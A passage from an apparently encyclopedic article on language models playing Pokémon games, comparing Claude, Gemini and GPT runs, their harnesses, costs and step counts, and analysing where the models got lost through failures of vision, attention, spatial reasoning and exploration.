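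No one changed the harness during the second run, so in that sense the run was fully autonomous, as people have called it. But Zhang had developed the harness over 813 hours on the same game, adding each specialist to handle a particular place in Blue. The run showed that the finished system could complete Blue without help, but not how it would handle a game Zhang hadn't developed it on. Zhang took up that question later in 2025 with other Pokémon games.

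The harness could also hinder Gemini. On the Cycling Road, a slope constantly pushes the player south, and two tiles are closed on every side except the north. A person can escape them by pressing buttons quickly, but Zhang's software put a delay between presses that made walking out impossible. In one run, Gemini landed on one of these tiles and spent four hours trying walking, an Escape Rope and Dig before it tried Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited.

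### Whether Gemini was better than Claude

In April 2025, while the first run was still going, Google began to promote Gemini's progress. Gemini had come nearly twice as far through the game as Claude, and had taken about 68,000 steps compared with Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, wrote that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness".

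When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." He did not think the stream showed that Gemini was the better player, and he told viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. He added that Claude's setup had many shortcomings and that he had wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reaches much the same conclusion. Bradshaw watched both streams and found that both models were good at short-term reasoning and battles but easily got lost and distracted. A friend of his tried models from all three companies on one basic harness. The friend's early impression was that Gemini was notably better at making a map for itself, while Claude gave up hopeless objectives sooner. Without a refined harness, all the models struggled to leave the hero's bedroom.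 Bradshaw estimated that a proper comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time the companies would have released new models.

One reader found this unfair to Gemini, writing that nobody had claimed the stream was a rigorous test and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was an achievement whether or not it matched Claude's setup. The run did show for the first time that a language model with no special training could get deep into the game. But it was weak evidence of which company had the better model, and Google's charts encouraged that comparison.

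Some of the early gap between Gemini and Claude may have come from Gemini remembering that, to leave Cerulean City, the player has to find and cut down a small tree on the east side. Followers of the Claude stream later gave this as the reason Gemini got so much further than an early Claude. Later Claude models also remembered the tree.

### Gemini with weaker harnesses

After the criticism of 2025, Zhang reworked the harness again, starting with his next game that summer. He replaced the specialists he had prepared with general tools. Karten and colleagues write that Gemini could now define its own helper agents, write and run code, and edit a notepad. It had to build any pathfinder it used. Gitpedia's *Continual harness* now lists the Gemini Plays Pokémon software, which Zhang had not released in spring 2025, as part of a public code repository.

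In early 2026, about two months before Claude's win, Gemini returned to Blue and finished it with a harness that the stream's notes describe as weak. Zhang had removed the minimap, the prepared pathfinder and boulder solver, the data on which tiles the player can enter, and some other aids. Gemini could still write Python scripts to plan its routes.

The scripts helped considerably, but they still needed a map. In the 2025 runs, the harness had copied the map from the game's memory. Now Gemini had to tell walls from floor and keep track of both, which the original harness was meant to do for it.

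This harness seems to have been comparable to Claude's. Claude still had walkability data and its navigation tool, which Gemini lacked, but Gemini could run its own programs.

In the 2026 run, a later model completed the game without a map or a boulder solver made by someone else. This removes one doubt about Gemini's earlier wins, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done the same. That model couldn't read the screen reliably, and in the first run it repeatedly stopped making progress until Zhang gave it another tool.

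### o3 and GPT-5 on Pokémon Red

The developer Clad3815 runs GPT Plays Pokémon, the equivalent stream for OpenAI's models. Clad3815 has also published the code for a later version of the project, which plays the remake *FireRed* and has a live web page for monitoring the model, according to MeshKore's *gpt-play-pokemon-firered* (2026).

The harness for Red had many of the same parts as Gemini's. Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* describes what viewers saw during the GPT-5 run. The model worked from screenshots and had a simplified minimap that helped it remember places. One window showed its reasoning, including its analysis of its mistakes, and another showed its next goals, items and team. It played slowly. Naming a Pokémon could take several minutes because the game makes the player pick letters from a grid.

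A viewer in *Livestream*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the o3 run, tried to infer more about the harness from the token counts. About 45,000 tokens appeared to stay the same between turns, so OpenAI's servers could reuse earlier processing, and each turn added 10,000 to 15,000 new ones. The model was therefore reading more than 50,000 tokens for an action as simple as pressing A. The viewer also thought that the harness maintained an edited memory text, used data from inside the game, and made a separate call to identify mistakes in play, which would be very similar to Gemini's critic. These are one person's inferences, though they fit what the stream showed.

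o3 began well. It chose Bulbasaur, whose grass moves are strong against the first two gyms, and earned the first badge after 710 steps and about 12 hours. The thread compared this with 5,000 steps for Claude 3.7 and about 35 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it measured one rival in steps and the other in hours.

o3 then slowed down. Nintendo Life (2025) reported two badges after 80 hours and thought the internet was right to make fun of it. Popverse's *There's an AI currently playing Pokémon Red on Twitch* reported three badges after almost 150 hours and concluded that AI would never surpass people at the game "at this rate". Claude 3.7 had taken a similar time to earn its third badge in Anthropic's test and got no further, but o3 finished the game after a little over 15 days. At the time of the Popverse report, it was about 40 percent of the way through its run, with five badges and the Elite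 Four remaining.

GPT-5 then finished Red in 6,470 steps over about seven days. Each step is a turn, which can move the character many squares. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* incorrectly describes the steps as the character's footsteps. GPT-5 relied mostly on one very strong Pokémon.

GPT-5 took a third as many steps as o3, but its average step took around 90 seconds and o3's around 70, so it was only about twice as fast in days. Headlines usually called it three times as fast, which is true only of steps. Gemini's second run also made fewer but slower decisions than its first, taking about a third of the steps and half the time. In both cases, the step count alone exaggerates the gain in speed.

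TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* attributes the improvement to fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills and better planning. All three are plausible, and a single stroke of luck would rarely halve the completion time. However, each model had only one run, and the explanation assumes that the developer didn't change the harness between runs. As with Claude's models, the large difference between generations of OpenAI's models is probably real, but the reasons for it are mostly guesswork.

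Comparisons across companies are even less reliable. o3 used half as many steps as Gemini did in its second run, but the elapsed times were closer. Gemini took 406.5 hours, or about 17 days, and o3 took more than 15 days. The step counts differ so much largely because each turn on the OpenAI stream took nearly twice as long. No one has run all the models through the whole game on one harness, partly because of the expense, as the three main developers each get free use of only one company's models.

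The "world record" in the headlines applies only to language models. A reader of *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* pointed to PokeBotBad, a program written to finish the game quickly without exploiting glitches. In February 2017 it finished in 1 hour, 48 minutes and 27 seconds, faster than any human had managed at the time. The bot's time shows how much of a seven-day run is thinking time and wasted effort, but not how well a general model can work things out, because its programmers had put the knowledge of the game into the code.

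### Newer play on Red

After these wins, both streams moved on to later Pokémon games, although Gemini also returned to Blue. Most of the more recent play on Red has come from research experiments, which run many short attempts instead of one long one. Karten and colleagues used three Gemini 3 models on Red and stopped at the third badge. They ran at least three attempts with each setup to test whether a harness that rewrites itself during play can do the work that Zhang had done by hand.

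In September 2026, *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on classic Pokémon games and fan-made games based on them. Its full course has ten milestones: the first Pokémon, the eight badges and the Elite Four. The model quickly got its first Pokémon in the classic *Pokémon Crystal* but never got one in the fan-made *Pokémon Prism*. Leading models can recall the order of events in Red almost perfectly, but less than 30 percent of it for the fan-made games. Finishing Red, even with a bare harness, is therefore weak evidence that a model could find its way through an unfamiliar game.

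## Runs on later Pokémon games

Later Pokémon games are a fairer test of a harness than the game its developer built it for. But they also have different graphics and maps, and a model's training data may include more or less about them. None of the runs below changed only one of these factors.

| Model | Game | Harness | Steps | Time | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yellow Legacy, hard setting | Zhang's | – | – | Completion |
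| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Zhang's, with general tools | About 24,200 | – | All 16 badges and the final boss |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crystal | The same | Accounts conflict | – | Four badges when its rival finished |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly small | 9,454 | 108 hours | Completion |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's run | FireRed | Screenshots only | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Completion |
| Claude Fable 5, independent run | FireRed | Screenshots and notes | 2,000 (limit) | 6 h 45 min | First badge |
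| Claude Fable 5 | Crystal | Screenshots and notes | 763, with restarts | – | The first route |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sapphire | Screenshots and notes | 2,000 (limit) | 7 h 11 min | Second gym |
| Claude Fable 5 | Team Rocket Edition | Screenshots and notes | 2,000 (limit) | 8 h 43 min | First mission |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Brown | – | 6,618 in one maze | – | First maze |

### What the later games add

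*Pokémon Crystal*, for the Game Boy Color, is much longer than *Pokémon Red*. It begins in a new region, Johto, which has eight gyms and leads to an Elite Four and a Champion. The player can then cross into Kanto, the region of the first games, to earn eight more badges and fight a final battle against Red, the hero of *Pokémon Red*. "Finishing" Crystal can mean either entering the Hall of Fame or beating Red, which takes much longer.

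*Ruby*, *Sapphire* and *Emerald*, for the Game Boy Advance, are set in a third region, Hoenn. Their screen shows 15 by 10 tiles instead of 10 by 9, so each picture covers more of the map. The maps are also larger, and the obstacles include cracked floors that give way, muddy slopes that need a fast bicycle and passages on the sea floor. Karten and colleagues point out that reaching the first gym in *Emerald* takes substantial exploration and backtracking, although the route looks straight. The player walks north to battle a rival, returns to the professor's laboratory and only then heads west. Their contest on *Emerald* stopped at that gym.

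FireRed is a 2004 Game Boy Advance remake of Red (Engadget, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). It keeps the towns, the gyms and most of the story but redraws everything in more detail. The streams of Red and Blue already used versions with added color, so the main gain is that things look more distinct. Claude confused Pokémon Centers with shops in Red, but in FireRed the Centers have clear red roofs and the shops have blue ones, so a model is less likely to mix them up.

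Fans have also made altered versions of the original games. *Yellow Legacy* is based on *Pokémon Yellow*, a revised edition of *Red* and *Blue*, and has harder battles in a familiar world. Other versions also replace the map and story, so they test how a model plays in an unfamiliar world.

### Gemini and GPT-5.1 on Crystal

Zhang's Gemini project later cleared Yellow Legacy on its hard setting, according to the *Continual Harness* project page by Karten and colleagues. This is good evidence that Gemini could handle stronger opponents, but weaker evidence about navigation, since the game still takes place in Kanto.

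In Crystal, Gemini had to find its way through a different region. In late 2025 Zhang started a race on stream between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models played in the Gemini Plays Pokémon harness. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges, beat the Elite Four and the Champion, and then beat Red in a seven-hour battle. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had won only four badges.

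Sources disagree on the size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead. Aigazine reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat Red at around turn 24,178 and that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the end at around turn 42,108. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the account that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only four badges. 前沿哨所's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025) says that the older model kept going in circles in places such as the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower players normally climb soon after the fourth badge, which fits that account. The same article says Gemini 3 Pro needed half the turns and 60 percent fewer tokens, which probably describes progress up to a point that both models had reached. Quantum Zeitgeist calls Gemini 3 Pro at least twice as fast and mentions estimates of eight times. The higher figure must include a guess at how long the older model would have taken to finish the game.

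The race is still one of the best public comparisons of two model generations, because both models started the same game at the same time with the same tools available. Each played only once, but a gap of twelve badges and two final battles is too large for one lucky find to explain.

The two harnesses started out identical but diverged because each model could build its own tools as it played. A better pathfinder would have helped the model that wrote it. Programming skill is reasonable to measure, but the result combines it with skill at playing.

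Hours are a poor measure of this race because Gemini 3 Pro was often overloaded and down for long stretches, according to a remark by Zhang that a reader quotes in alphabetting's *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, an online discussion of Zhang's post. Karten and colleagues mention a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro but don't name the game, so the figure may come from a different run.

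Another reader in that discussion multiplied 1.88 billion tokens by the price of Gemini's output and got $22,560 for the playthrough. This is almost certainly too high. The total averages about 78,000 tokens for each of the 24,178 turns, far more than a model writes to choose a few button presses. Most of those tokens must have been instructions, summaries and earlier turns that the harness sent back to the model, and companies charge less for input than for output.

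GPT-5.1 also completed Crystal in late 2025, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, perhaps three times as long as a human player needs. Its harness was fairly small, though it seems to have included a minimap. GPT-5.1 took less time than GPT-5, which had spent about seven days on Red, a shorter game. GPT-5.1's steps averaged 41 seconds, compared with about 90 for GPT-5.

GPT-5.1 used well under half as many steps as Gemini 3 Pro on the same game. The counts don't show which model played better, because the two harnesses allowed different amounts of movement per step. GPT-5.1's 9,454 steps may also run only to the Hall of Fame, in which case they leave out eight badges and the battle with Red, which Gemini's total includes.

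### Claude Fable 5 finishes FireRed

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had beaten FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model received raw screenshots with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game's memory. Anthropic said that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools.

Opus 4.7 had finished Red only a month earlier, using a harness that still identified walkable tiles and moved the character to chosen squares. Fable 5 had neither aid and received only raw screenshots. On an earlier benchmark with the same restriction to raw screenshots, the best model completed less than one percent of Crystal.

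Anthropic did not publish the harness or disclose how many steps or hours the run took, what it cost, or how many attempts were made. The number of attempts matters most, because a success on the first try would mean more than the best of twenty. The phrase "vision alone" also doesn't explain how the model kept track of its progress. Over a whole playthrough, it must have relied on some form of summary or notes.

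Qingze Hu, an independent developer, built the stripped-down harness in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* to test the claim. On July 13, 2026, Fable 5 used it to play a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. The model chose Bulbasaur and beat its rival by turn 72, delivered a parcel to the professor by turn 278, and won the first badge at turn 1,785, when the run had cost $65.40. At the 2,000-turn limit, it was on the road to Mt. Moon with three Pokémon, and the run had cost $73.50.

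The slowest stretch was Viridian Forest. According to the log, Fable 5 defeated the forest's trainers at turn 679 and reached the next city at turn 1,381. Catching a Pikachu took some of the roughly 700 turns in between, but the forest still accounts for a large share of the run. Fable 5 took about two and a half times as many steps to reach its first badge as o3 had in Red, but only about half the time.

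Hu concludes that finishing the game at this pace is a matter of budget and expects a full run to take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars. The run supports this estimate only loosely. Hu notes that the 2,000 turns moved the in-game clock forward by 19 minutes and that a person needs about 25 hours to finish, which implies roughly 158,000 turns and $5,800. Hu later estimates that the run covered about 10 percent of the main story, which implies 20,000 turns and about $735. Neither calculation accounts for harder places later in the game, such as Silph Co. and Victory Road.

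The clock reading also conflicts with Hu's statement that the game ran in real time and never paused while the model was thinking. The clock should then have advanced by nearly seven hours. The game probably did pause between turns, which makes little difference in Pokémon.

The test therefore confirms that Fable 5 can make steady progress in FireRed from screenshots and its own notes, which is part of what Anthropic claimed. The only evidence that it can do so reliably through the whole game is Anthropic's one reported success. Hu has since tried the same game with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, again with vision alone.

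### The same model on Crystal and Sapphire

Hu also ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Crystal with the same harness, but it never got past Route 29, the first road out of the starting town. The model correctly worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them, tested the gaps one by one, and recorded its failures. Hu takes the contrast with FireRed as a sign that the model depends on detailed memory of the game's region, which it has for Kanto but not for Johto.

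The contrast with FireRed is weaker than it first appears, because the Crystal attempts were too short to show that the model would have stayed stuck. The Crystal session lasted 763 turns and ended when Hu's credit ran out, but restarts sent the model back to the beginning three times, so a typical attempt had perhaps 250 turns or fewer. In FireRed, Fable 5 had only just finished its first errand at turn 278, although it had crossed its first road by then, which is still a real difference.

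Fable 5 did much better in Sapphire than in FireRed. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that on August 7, 2026, the model won its first badge at about turn 1,110, almost 700 turns sooner than in FireRed. It then rescued a stolen delivery, sailed to an island town and beat all three ordinary trainers in the second gym. The 2,000-turn limit stopped it just before the gym leader. The run cost $93.87.

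The route to the first gym is, if anything, longer in Hoenn than in Kanto, so an easier route probably doesn't explain the improvement. Hu credits two changes to the harness. The instructions no longer specified what the model should put in its notes, and they no longer included advice to keep button sequences short. The model's average sequence grew from 3.3 presses to 4.3, and its longest from 8 to 13.

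Longer button sequences reduce the number of turns even if the model plays no better. At those averages, the first badge took about 6,000 presses in FireRed and 4,700 in Sapphire. Turns fell by 38 percent but presses fell by only about 21 percent, so much of the apparent gain came from making more presses per turn. The rest could be due to better notes, the different game or luck.

The goal of the 2025 Emerald contest was to reach the first gym, which is also the first gym in Sapphire because both games start in the same part of Hoenn. Karten and colleagues report that average human players took 82 minutes to get there in Emerald. Fable 5 took about four hours in Sapphire, estimated from the average pace of its run. No frontier model in the contest made more than trivial progress without an elaborate harness.

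### Fan-made games

People have written guides to all the official games and discussed them for two decades or more, and Fable 5 could name upcoming events in both Kanto and Hoenn. Hu therefore chose *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, the Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game that came out in January 2026. The player is a new recruit in the enemy criminal gang from Red and starts at its base on Five Island. In Hu's *The Brave Wanderer*, the model again gets 2,000 turns, one screenshot at a time and its own notes.

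The run on the fan-made game got only to the middle of the first mission, a point Hu estimates a person would reach in 40 to 60 minutes. In the same number of turns, the FireRed run covered two and a half to three hours of human play, about three times as much. Hu also estimates that the runs completed about 1 and 10 percent of their main stories, respectively. The threefold gap in playing time is more useful than this tenfold gap, which mostly reflects the fan-made game's length of 60 to 80 hours or more for a person.

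Fable 5 could still function in an unfamiliar game, but it had trouble finding places. It learned the menus, and after losing to another recruit, it trained and won the rematch. The share of repeated pictures was 11 percent, close to the 8 percent in FireRed, so the model was not spending its time standing still. However, it walked past a Pokémon Center at turn 456, accepted an errand to the building about 1,100 turns later, and still had not found it when the run ended.

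The model used the word "blocked" 905 times, up from 264 in the FireRed run. It also wrote 80 percent more text, so the word came up about twice as often for the same amount of text. The run cost $113.44, over 50 percent more than the FireRed run, because the model wrote more.

Hu acknowledges that the two games differ in more than how well the model knows them. FireRed begins in a small village with two houses and a laboratory, while Team Rocket Edition begins in a warehouse maze that FireRed players enter only near the end. A model that knew both games equally well would probably still take longer to leave the warehouse. Hu describes the harness as the same one used for FireRed, but the Sapphire run, which came between the two, used revised instructions. If Hu kept those revisions, the model had a better harness for the fan-made game, and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

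Later evidence supports this. 网易's *宝可梦才是AI最严厉的父亲。* (2026) ("Pokémon is AI's strictest father") describes a run by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 on *Pokémon Brown*, a fan-made game. The model made 6,618 decisions in the first maze and did not get out. The article credits the run only to "someone" and gets at least one earlier result wrong. It says Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to leave the hero's house, but Anthropic's chart shows that failure for Claude 3.0. The number therefore deserves some caution, but the failure resembles that of Gemini 3.6 Flash in the fan-made *Prism*.

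Together, these runs cast doubt on whether a model that can finish FireRed could finish other games of similar difficulty. They don't show how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge and how much from harder maps. To separate the two, Hu plans to rearrange FireRed's geography but keep its graphics and rules. A model that relies on its memory of Kanto would then look for towns in the wrong places.

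## Where the models got lost and why

In Pokémon Red and Blue, the models lost most of their time trying to get from one place to another. Every obstacle that held Claude up for weeks was something it had to find, reach or open, not a battle. Stalls that look alike can have different causes. A model that walks past the same tree for days may be unable to tell it from the trees around it. Or it may overlook the tree while searching for an open path, then recognize it easily on the way back, when it is no longer searching.

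Four kinds of failure explain most of what viewers saw:

- The model can't make out an object or takes it for something else, which is a failure of vision.
- It can identify the object at other times but takes no account of it now, which is a failure of attention.
- It knows where things are but can't work out how to reach them, which is a failure of spatial reasoning.
- It has no method for covering the places it hasn't tried, so it repeats some and never gets to others. This is a failure of exploration.

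| Place | Model | Time lost | Likely main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hero's bedroom | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 50 to 70 actions, sometimes hundreds | Vision |
| Mt. Moon | Claude 3.7 | 78 and 69 hours, later over 100 returns by Dig | Exploration |
| The tree in Cerulean City | Claude 3.7 | Probably ended the run | Vision |
| Rocket Hideout | Opus 4.5 | About 9,000 steps at one spot | Attention |
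| Erika's gym | Opus 4.5 | About 8,000 steps | Attention |
| Cinnabar Mansion | Opus 4.5 | 112,000 steps | Spatial reasoning |
| Victory Road | Opus 4.6 | Months | Disputed |

The last column is a judgment from the models' behavior, and most of these stalls had more than one cause.

### The bedroom and Viridian Forest

The game starts in the hero's bedroom, and the only way out is a staircase in the back right corner. According to *Research Notes*, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 usually walked straight to the bed or a potted plant, stating confidently that the stairs were there. They then wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more before finding the real stairs, mostly by accident. In one attempt o3 went directly to the staircase, which the other models never did. In another it spent hundreds of actions mistaking the bed for a staircase.

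The main problem was probably vision, since the room is small and the harness had colored every blocked square red and every open one cyan. The models made similar mistakes outdoors. They identified open ground as a building and walked back and forth looking for its door, or tried to enter a real building from every side. Sometimes, after a couple of hundred actions, a model wrote that it could now see the door, then walked in.

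People get stuck in this house too, because they don't realize the carpet is the exit. A reader of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* pointed out that the remake FireRed makes the carpet stick out, apparently because so many children missed it.

A wrong guess about an exit does more damage when the model keeps acting on it. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering a range of video games, reports a score of zero for o3-mini on Pokémon Red and 83.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3-mini kept walking down, probably because it had assumed the exit was there. Trying another direction after a few failures would have taken almost no effort.

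On the public stream, Claude 3.7 was stuck in Viridian Forest, the first maze, for over a day. *Research Notes* describes a test of what the model could see there. When asked to draw a text map of its surroundings while standing in tall grass, Claude drew an almost solid forest with no landmarks.

The same experimenter marked every square Claude had already visited in blue to help it explore. The markings had little effect until the experimenter instructed Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", a standard programming method that follows one path to its end, then goes back to the last junction and takes the next path. Claude then searched in a fairly orderly way, though it lost confidence just short of the exit. It evidently could use this method but hadn't done so without a reminder.

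### Mt. Moon and the Dig loop

In Mt. Moon, the player has to find the right sequence of ladders and remember which ones lead nowhere. Claude 3.7 spent 78 hours there in its second public run and 69 in its third.

Bradshaw describes several failures during those 69 hours. Claude tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and didn't understand why nothing happened. It inched along solid walls looking for exits. It kept taking a short route that led nowhere instead of the longer correct one. At times, it searched a blank rock wall for a path to Vermilion City that would avoid the cave.

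By late April 2025, Claude was back in Mt. Moon with a Diglett, a Pokémon that knew the move Dig. Claude would get lost, use Dig to leave the cave, walk back in and get lost again. *Research Notes* reports that this had happened more than 100 times.

Leaving a cave when lost is reasonable if the player remembers what they found inside, but Claude kept only what it had written down. Each time it used Dig, it lost its place in the cave, and its next summary dropped much of what it had learned there. It therefore kept exploring the first part of the maze and seldom reached the rest. Walking on at random might have worked better, because Claude would at least have stayed in the cave.

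The loop was not peculiar to one model. Viewers came to regard Dig as a danger to every Claude that had it.

### Leaving Cerulean City

To go south from Cerulean City, the player walks through a burgled house and out of its back door. Claude 3.7 marked the house as explored without entering the back half, so it missed the exit for days. When it got out, it jumped down a ledge to talk to a person outside the gym, as Issy van der Velde reported in *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red*. The player can't climb back up a ledge, so Claude was back in the city after dozens of hours of trying to leave.

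Claude then got stuck in a back garden. The exits are the houses' back doors, which the game doesn't draw, so better vision would not have helped. Van der Velde thought a frustrated person would try walking into the walls, which would have worked. Claude spent many hours walking into walls elsewhere, but in the garden it once stood right next to the exit and turned west instead.

The player later needs to go east, but a small tree blocks the way until a Pokémon cuts it down. Claude 3.7 had cut a tree that stood by itself near the third gym, but it couldn't pick out the right one among many. *Research Notes* concludes that bad vision almost certainly ended the run here. Hershey similarly says in Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* that Claude is "not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all", although it handled the game's text well.

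Gemini got past the same tree in spring 2025, but its harness read such trees from the game's memory and labeled them in text, so this is not evidence of better vision. However, one viewer found that Gemini could sometimes identify the tree from a screenshot, while Claude never could.

Words could also mislead the model about space. Claude had trouble boarding the S.S. Anne because its instructions said to walk "up the gangplank". The player has to walk down on the screen, but Claude wrote itself a reminder to press up.

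### The spinner floor and Erika's gym

In the Rocket Hideout, stepping on an arrow tile sends the player sliding across the floor until something stops them. To get across, the player has to work out where each arrow leads and find a series that ends at the goal. The correct route often starts by leading away from the goal.

Opus 4.5 lost about 9,000 steps near two arrows that pointed left. The arrows were the only way forward, but the elevator it was trying to reach was to the right. A friend of Bradshaw's who watched the run estimated that the model visited the spot dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five visits. It also mistook a gray wall for the elevator and tried to step onto green boxes as if they were arrows.

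Elsewhere in the building, Claude could usually tell boxes from arrows. Poor vision alone should have caused the same confusion everywhere, so this looks more like a failure of attention, which got worse when Claude thought it was close to its goal. The harness now marked spinning tiles as obstacles, which may have added to the confusion by making the two arrows Claude needed look like squares it couldn't enter.

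Google's researchers noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro often got stuck in places with a similar layout, which they call a "topological trap". The goal appears to be close and easy to reach, but the only real route is a long detour. One example is the spinner floor where Gemini needed its pathfinder. They give two more:

- The maze on Route 13 has a single correct path, through a narrow pass at the top.
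- On the third floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right all the way to a switch in the upper left, ignoring the ladders, exits and other boulders to the south.

The short route in Mt. Moon and Opus 4.5's elevator both fit the pattern. A model that picks each move to get closer to the goal will fail in all of these places, no matter how good its vision is.

Opus 4.5's failure to find the tree outside Erika's gym is harder to explain by layout. It walked around the top of the building for about 8,000 steps, looking for an opening. It knew that the move Cut was involved and tried to cut through the gym's roof. Viewers saw it pass the tree, in plain view, while it was looking for an open path. It noticed the tree minutes later on its way back, after it had given up on finding an open path.

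When Claude came back after the hideout, it found the way into the gym almost immediately. The model and the picture were the same, so the information must have been available the first time. But the text in its context window had changed, and no longer included page after page about finding an open path. Bradshaw's friend compares this to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice a man in a gorilla suit. Chance may also have played a part, because Claude then took a few more hours to notice the trees inside the gym that block the way to Erika.

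### The Cinnabar Mansion

The longest stall was in the Cinnabar Mansion, where the player searches several floors for the key to the seventh gym. Every switch flips the same barriers between two arrangements, opening some and closing others, many of them out of sight. The building is effectively two mazes, and the player can cross between them at any switch. A player who realizes this can map each maze separately. Otherwise, the player will find passages closed that were recorded as open, and may conclude that the notes are wrong.

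Opus 4.5 never connected its switch presses with the state of the barriers. It constantly made mistakes, wrote them down and then relied on them. Its 112,000 steps there would have taken nearly 700 hours at the pace of the first part of the run. When the model did find the key, viewers thought it had been lucky.

Claude got lost partly because of poor spatial reasoning, but a correct map would not have been enough, since the walls moved. Claude also had to keep track of their current arrangement across hundreds of context resets. Better vision would have helped it notice a barrier on the screen, but not one on another floor.

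### What Gemini's pathfinder could do

Despite these stalls, language models in 2025 could solve some mazes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pathfinder solved the spinner floor on its first attempt, found a way through the Route 13 maze, and planned routes through the Safari Zone's four maps. Its longest routes had 150 moves. The separate boulder solver also got some of its puzzles right the first time. Both worked only from text.

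Route-planning ability depended on the model. In the same harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't plan routes of similar length and often failed to find simpler ones.

Models did much worse on other tests of spatial reasoning from text. *Research Notes* reports that Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 could not produce a usable map of an area, even when the harness gave them exact data on which squares were blocked. Their maps often had inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of simple grid-based games in text form, also found that models frequently misread the layout and wandered. Errors in reading images can't explain these failures, because the models didn't need to read any.

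Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore good at using a map but bad at making one. The pathfinder didn't have to make one because the harness supplied a map that was accurate for every explored square.

Gemini had the pathfinder by the time it reached the Safari Zone in both of its full runs, but it still needed repeated visits in each. A pathfinder can plan a route only to a place that the model has already found and chosen. Once the harness handled vision and mapping, spatial reasoning was probably not Gemini's weakest ability. Claude 3.7 and Opus 4.5 did not have the same help on stream, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them.

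### The switch in Victory Road

In Victory Road's boulder puzzles, the player has to find a switch on the floor, work out how to push a boulder onto it, and push it there without getting it stuck against a wall. Opus 4.6 failed at this for months. According to the main account of Claude's eventual win, the model couldn't see the switches. A viewer who had followed the run closely disagreed, and described in some detail what Opus 4.6 wrote.

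According to this viewer, the model recognized the switch as an unusual tile but most often decided it was an item, and it tended to ignore items. When it found that this was wrong, it dismissed the tile as decoration. Occasionally it suggested that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder onto it on purpose. It once wrote down what the switches looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

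If this is accurate, Opus 4.6 saw the switch, because it couldn't have usefully described a tile it never saw. The viewer thinks it failed because of poor reasoning, strategy and memory for images. A child who reaches Victory Road has seen dozens of items and knows that the switch isn't one, but Claude no longer had any images from earlier in the game.

The viewer's account is consistent with problems in both attention and exploration. A person who needs to put a boulder somewhere would look for the one tile that looks different. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote down this idea, then noticed a ladder or an untried square and went back to testing random positions or bumping into walls in search of invisible doors. It could search systematically, as it did in the first puzzle, but trying every position was hopeless in the later ones.

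Even once the models knew where the switch was, they had trouble with spatial reasoning. Opus 4.7 lost nearly a day to this on one puzzle, and the same difficulty slowed Gemini 2.5 Pro even though the harness labeled the puzzle pieces.

The two accounts of Opus 4.6 may differ less than they seem to. Noticing that a tile looks odd and recognizing it as a switch are both part of seeing, and a model may do the first without the second. Better vision could have made the correct interpretation more obvious to Opus 4.7, so it depended less on strategy. The viewer's account still seems more convincing for Opus 4.6, because the note about the switches is hard to explain otherwise. It is less certain for Opus 4.5, because the viewer only vaguely remembered that model noticing the tile.

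Viewers can be fairly sure where a model stood, which buttons it pressed and how often it came back, but it is harder to tell from a log why it did these things. If a model correctly describes something on the screen, that is good evidence that it could see it. If it doesn't mention something, it may still have seen it, since it doesn't write down everything it takes in. A model can also describe things that aren't there, such as the elevator in the gray wall. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu adds that a model's account of its own thinking doesn't directly show what happens inside the network. The reasoning logged in Hu's run was also only a summary.

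Bradshaw's friend suspects that the model's attention mechanisms filter out whatever seems irrelevant, so that information effectively doesn't reach the part that makes decisions. This is a reasonable guess, but watching a stream can't confirm it. A more direct test would be to show the model the same screenshot in a new conversation and ask what is on a particular square. A correct answer would rule out vision as the main problem, at least for that screenshot.

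### What newer models do better

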